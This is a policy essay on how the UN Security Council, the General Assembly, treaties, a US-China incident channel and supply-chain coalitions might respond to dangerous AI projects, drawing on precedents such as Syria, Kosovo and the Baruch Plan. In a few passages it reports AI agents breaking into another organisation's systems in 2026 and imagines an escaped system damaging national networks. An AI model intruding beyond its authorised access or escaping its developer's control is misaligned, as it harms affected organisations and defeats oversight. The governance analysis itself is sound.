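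A state can vote on enforcement measures against itself because the Charter's drafters deliberately limited a party's duty to abstain to the peaceful settlement of disputes. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the main lines of the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. They accepted that a party should abstain when the Council recommends terms for settling its dispute, because voting would be a little like judging its own case. But coercing a great power would probably mean a world war, which they were founding the UN to prevent. The Soviet Union and the United States Senate would also have rejected an organisation that could order an attack on their country.

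Even the narrower duty to abstain has little force in practice. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute, but the veto stood.

A permanent member can't veto a discussion of its own conduct, because votes on the agenda are procedural. On 31 January 2022, ten members voted to hold a meeting about the Russian troops around Ukraine, over Russian and Chinese objections. Nine members could force a similar meeting about an American or Chinese AI project, and the government concerned would have to defend the project in public.

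### Binding others, or recording a deal

The Council therefore cannot coerce the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. It could still stop dangerous work from spreading to other countries and make an agreement between the two binding on all countries.

The removal of Syria's chemical weapons is a good precedent for having the Council endorse a deal that major powers have already reached. On 14 September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. Thirteen days later the Council wrote the plan into resolution 2118, which bound Syria and warned of Chapter VII measures if it did not comply. Most of the declared stockpile left the country within a year. But enforcement depended on the powers continuing to agree, and when investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again, Russia and China vetoed sanctions.

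An AI deal recorded in this way could bind the United States and China too, since law-making resolutions apply to every UN member. Each would gain some assurance that a forbidden project could not move to a third country. Russia, Britain and France would have to support the text or at least abstain. States outside the negotiations would complain, as India did about resolution 1540, that powerful states were writing rules for everyone else. The complaint would be weaker if the United States and China, as the two leading developers, had accepted the same limits.

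The weak point is that if one of the two cheated, it could veto any penalty the Council had not approved in advance. The Iran snapback relied on advance approval, and the same device could in principle apply to a permanent member. But that member would first have to vote for it or abstain, and the dispute over whether the Iran snapback was valid suggests that the member would contest the penalties once they began.

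### How long a resolution takes

The Council may also agree too late. The length of the delay for a disease depends on which event one treats as the first alarm, so the table gives two dates for each disease. The last column uses an estimate from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs, and counts a task as one AI can complete if the model succeeds half the time.

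| First alarm | Resolution | Days | AI task length at the end, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1368, 12 September 2001 | 1 | 1.01 |
| The same attacks | 1373, 28 September 2001 | 17 | 1.1 |
| WHO's Ebola emergency, 8 August 2014 | 2177, 18 September 2014 | 41 | 1.3 |
| Guinea's report of Ebola, 23 March 2014 | 2177 | 179 | 3.1 |
| WHO's COVID-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | 2532, 1 July 2020 | 153 | 2.6 |
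| Reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | 2532 | 183 | 3.2 |

The UN panel estimates that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every four to seven months, a figure Tanner and colleagues also report. If the Council took as long over an AI alarm as the 183 days it took over COVID-19, the models in use when it voted could handle tasks about 1.8 to 3 times as long as the models that caused the alarm could. A threshold that diplomats agreed in January might describe ordinary models by July. Longer tasks do not make a model proportionally more dangerous, so the last column shows how outdated a draft might become, not how much the risk would grow.

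The delay may already have begun. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by early December the Council had adopted nothing in response. That gap of more than four months is longer than one doubling time.

Procedure explains very little of the delay. The Council can meet within hours, and in August 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened. After the September 2001 attacks, the damage was plain to everyone, no permanent member wanted to protect the attackers, and the United States, as the victim, led the push for resolution 1373. The COVID-19 text stalled in 2020 because two permanent members were arguing over blame. After an AI accident, the Council might vote within days if an escaped system had damaged both American and Chinese networks and nobody knew whose it was. If the system had clearly come from a laboratory in one of those countries, the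 talks could easily stall over blame again.

Delays can also follow a vote. Iran did not face sanctions until 145 days after the Council ordered it to stop enrichment, and dozens of states had still not submitted their first reports two years after resolution 1540. Either delay would defeat the purpose of a measure aimed at an AI training run that lasts a few months.

Council members could save time by agreeing privately, in advance, on the text of an incident resolution, with blanks for the facts. The text would define an incident and list first steps, such as disconnecting infected servers. A permanent member could still veto the resolution, but members would have settled some arguments about wording before anyone was accused.

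### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

The Assembly's main procedure for a blocked Council dates from the Korean War. The Council could recommend military help for South Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting it. He returned in August, and in November the Assembly adopted resolution 377A, known as *Uniting for Peace*, by 52 votes to 5. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. The Assembly may then recommend collective measures and, if it is not in session, hold an emergency special session within 24 hours. Nine Council members can call a session, and no permanent member can veto the call. A majority of UN members can also call one.

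The resolution provides for the Assembly to recommend armed force "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression", but not in the case of a mere threat. An AI project that had harmed nobody would at most be a threat, so under the resolution's terms the Assembly could recommend sanctions against it but not a strike.

In 1951, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended that every state stop sending China arms, petroleum, atomic energy materials and items useful for making weapons. A resolution asking states to stop exporting advanced chips to a particular country would be similar. Such recommendations are not binding, and they lack the priority over other treaties that Article 103 gives to Charter obligations, so a government that broke a trade agreement by following one would need some other defence.

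How much a General Assembly vote achieves depends on who already wants to act. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed Security Council draft resolutions on their attack on Egypt, and the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. Britain and France withdrew, mainly because the United States was putting heavy pressure on the pound. In March 2022, 141 states voted in the Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine and demand a withdrawal, but the war continued. The results of a vote about an American or Chinese AI project would probably be closer to those of the Ukraine vote. It could still help companies, investors and chip suppliers decide whom to deal with.

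Under a newer procedure, created by resolution 76/262 of April 2022, which Liechtenstein led, the Assembly's president must convene a debate within ten working days of any veto. No one has to request the debate. The Assembly need not decide anything, but the vetoing government has to expect questions from the full membership.

This rule applies only when a member casts a veto. The German climate draft of 2020 never reached a vote, and neither did the versions of the COVID-19 text that the United States and China disliked, so today's rule would not have covered them. Governments that want a public debate on AI therefore have a reason to put a draft to the vote even when they know it will be vetoed. France took the opposite view of the 2021 climate draft because it feared that a veto would set back the whole subject.

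Supporters could also turn to the General Assembly. Crisis Group reported that after the climate veto, some diplomats suggested taking a similar text there. The Assembly could have ordered a broader survey, not limited to places on the Council's agenda. The drawbacks were a new round of negotiations and a lower profile, since Assembly texts "can be anodyne". On AI, the Assembly already has a scientific panel and a forum for debate, but it can't compel states to act.

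### Treaties that send violations to the Council

Some arms control treaties let parties take suspected violations to the Council as a last resort. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Under Article VI, a party that believes another is breaking the treaty may complain to the Council with whatever evidence it has, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. An AI treaty could include the same clause instead of creating a new enforcement body.

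Nobody used Article VI for half a century, until Russia complained in October 2022 that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia proposed that a commission of all fifteen Council members investigate. On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for the proposal. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained.

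The complaint was weak, because UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no such weapons programme, and most members evidently did not believe there was one. We can therefore infer little from the outcome about how elected members would treat a well-documented case. But even if seven of the ten elected members had been convinced, the United States would have vetoed an investigation into itself. A complaint about an American or Chinese AI project would fail for the same reason.

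Referral works better when a technical body makes the finding and the accused state has no veto. The IAEA's board had years of inspection reports to draw on when it referred Iran to the Council in 2006. An AI treaty would benefit far more from an agency like the IAEA than from a clause like Article VI. The agency could publish its findings even if the Council did nothing.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed removing the veto in one field, atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented the plan to a new UN commission that June. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and Baruch told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn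 agreements". The United States would give up its own bombs, but only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union made a counter-proposal five days later. It wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs before discussing controls, and it refused to give up the veto. Its position was self-serving, since it was secretly building a bomb, but also understandable. The United States had a reliable majority in the UN of 1946, so without the veto the Soviet Union would have been outvoted on its own punishment, while the United States kept its weapons during the transition. That December, the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never carried out, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

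Baruch had added the clause on the veto himself. The American report on which he based his plan, by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, relied more on warning than on punishment. If a state seized the authority's plants, other states would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before it had a usable arsenal. Acheson thought the fight over the veto was a mistake, because no voting rule would make a great power submit to punishment without a war.

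His point applies to AI too, except that the warning might be much shorter. Inspectors who noticed a forbidden training run could have months or only weeks before it finished. A finished model can also be copied, unlike a bomb, which has to be built each time.

The commission's report also touched on Article 51, observing that a violation of the atomic treaty might be so grave as to "give rise to the inherent right of self-defence". The drafters of an AI treaty could cite this as early support for treating a forbidden project as grounds for force. But they would have to admit that the atomic treaty never came into existence, and that the sentence concerned a state secretly preparing atomic weapons, whose use would clearly be an armed attack.

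### Does a blocked Council make unilateral force lawful?

NATO's war over Kosovo is the leading case of states using force when the Council was blocked. Serbian forces were driving out Albanian civilians, and the Council had already found a threat there but had not authorised force. Russia and China made clear that they would veto any authorisation, and NATO governments never asked for a vote. They began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days.

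Defenders of the Kosovo war's legality start from Article 2(4)'s references to territorial integrity and the UN's purposes. They argue that NATO was not annexing anything and that protecting people is among those purposes. Two days into the bombing, the Council rejected by twelve votes to three a Russian draft resolution calling the campaign a violation of the Charter. In June it set up a UN administration in Kosovo based on the settlement the bombing had produced. Britain argued that force was lawful as an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe. Belgium told the International Court of Justice that a state of necessity justified the campaign.

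On the other side, the drafters added the phrase about territorial integrity to reassure small states, not to create exceptions. Refusing to condemn a war is also different from authorising it. Three of the twelve votes against the Russian draft came from permanent members that were bombing, and if defeating such a draft made force lawful, any permanent member could legalise its own wars. Most states rejected the British argument. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents well over a hundred developing countries, declared that the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" had no basis in the Charter. Several NATO governments said they did not want to set a precedent. An independent commission led by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham concluded that the war was "illegal but legitimate".

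The case against the legality of using force after a veto is stronger. The Charter gives permanent members the right to veto a resolution, even when the veto is selfish or disastrous, and it does not provide that the power to use force then passes to individual states.

In Kosovo the expulsions were already happening and reporters could film the refugees, whereas a government that bombed an AI laboratory would be acting on a forecast that many experts disputed. It could still claim that far more lives were at stake than in Kosovo and that waiting would leave no remedy. Relying on a disputed forecast would also weaken a plea of necessity. As the UN's International Law Commission restated it in 2001, necessity requires a "grave and imminent peril" and cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory rule. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression as such a rule.

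Kosovo is also a poor guide to strikes on the targets that matter most. NATO attacked a middling state that could not retaliate against its members' cities. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, and a strike on either could itself cause a catastrophe. "Illegal but legitimate" might be a fair verdict on a strike that destroyed a small rogue project and saved everyone, but nobody could know before the strike that this would be the verdict.

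### The American and Chinese incident channel

Since the Council cannot coerce the United States or China, an agreement between them could matter more than anything it adopts. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September 2026, and that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. The meeting was part of their regular trade talks, which also included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

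By Friday Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their summit in Washington to a further exchange by November and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces this White House wording. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses the usual term for AI.

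Five days is remarkably fast by the Council's standards, but then the two governments had agreed on very little. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

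A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI incidents than their 1963 hotline. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, a threshold that was easy to recognise. An AI agreement might require notification when an agent has entered another country's systems or when its developer cannot shut it down. The first condition would have covered several of the 2026 intrusions.

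Bessent set out broader aims in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also said that the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

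Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main reported result was an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which Bessent described to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it rests on a television interview. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but it would be hard to hold China to a commitment that only the American side has described.

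Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November, or to have published any rules for the incident channel by early December. Three days before the summit, the American Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global rules for AI while in Shenzhen. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

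The channel would be useful even with loose rules, because a government that receives a prompt warning can disconnect systems and is less likely to retaliate by mistake. It does nothing to prevent an incident, and other countries have no right to its alerts. China does not regard it as a substitute for wider rules. Its foreign ministry was asked in September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI, and answered that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

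### Coalitions and the Manchester Compact

Countries that control a necessary part of the AI supply chain can also act without the Council. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, including the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Taiwan, where most of those chips are made, endorsed its principles separately. The group's declaration is non-binding and has commercial and strategic aims, but the same governments could jointly refuse chips to a project they considered reckless, and nobody could veto that. They would be much less likely to refuse them to an American company. China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai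 in July.

Britain wants to get both camps to agree on one set of principles. In a speech on 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

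The G20 is a sensible place to try. All five permanent members belong to it, as do India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, so it would be hard to dismiss the compact as a Western project. The G20 has no enforcement powers, so a text negotiated there should worry Russia and the United States less than a Council draft would. But it works by consensus, so any member can block a text, not just the permanent five.

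A sentence on human control looks achievable, since Xi and Bessent both used similar language in November. Independent checks will be much harder, because outsiders would have to examine the most valuable models in the world, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary access for its own agencies. Even if all the members signed, the compact would have no penalty for a government that later ignored it.
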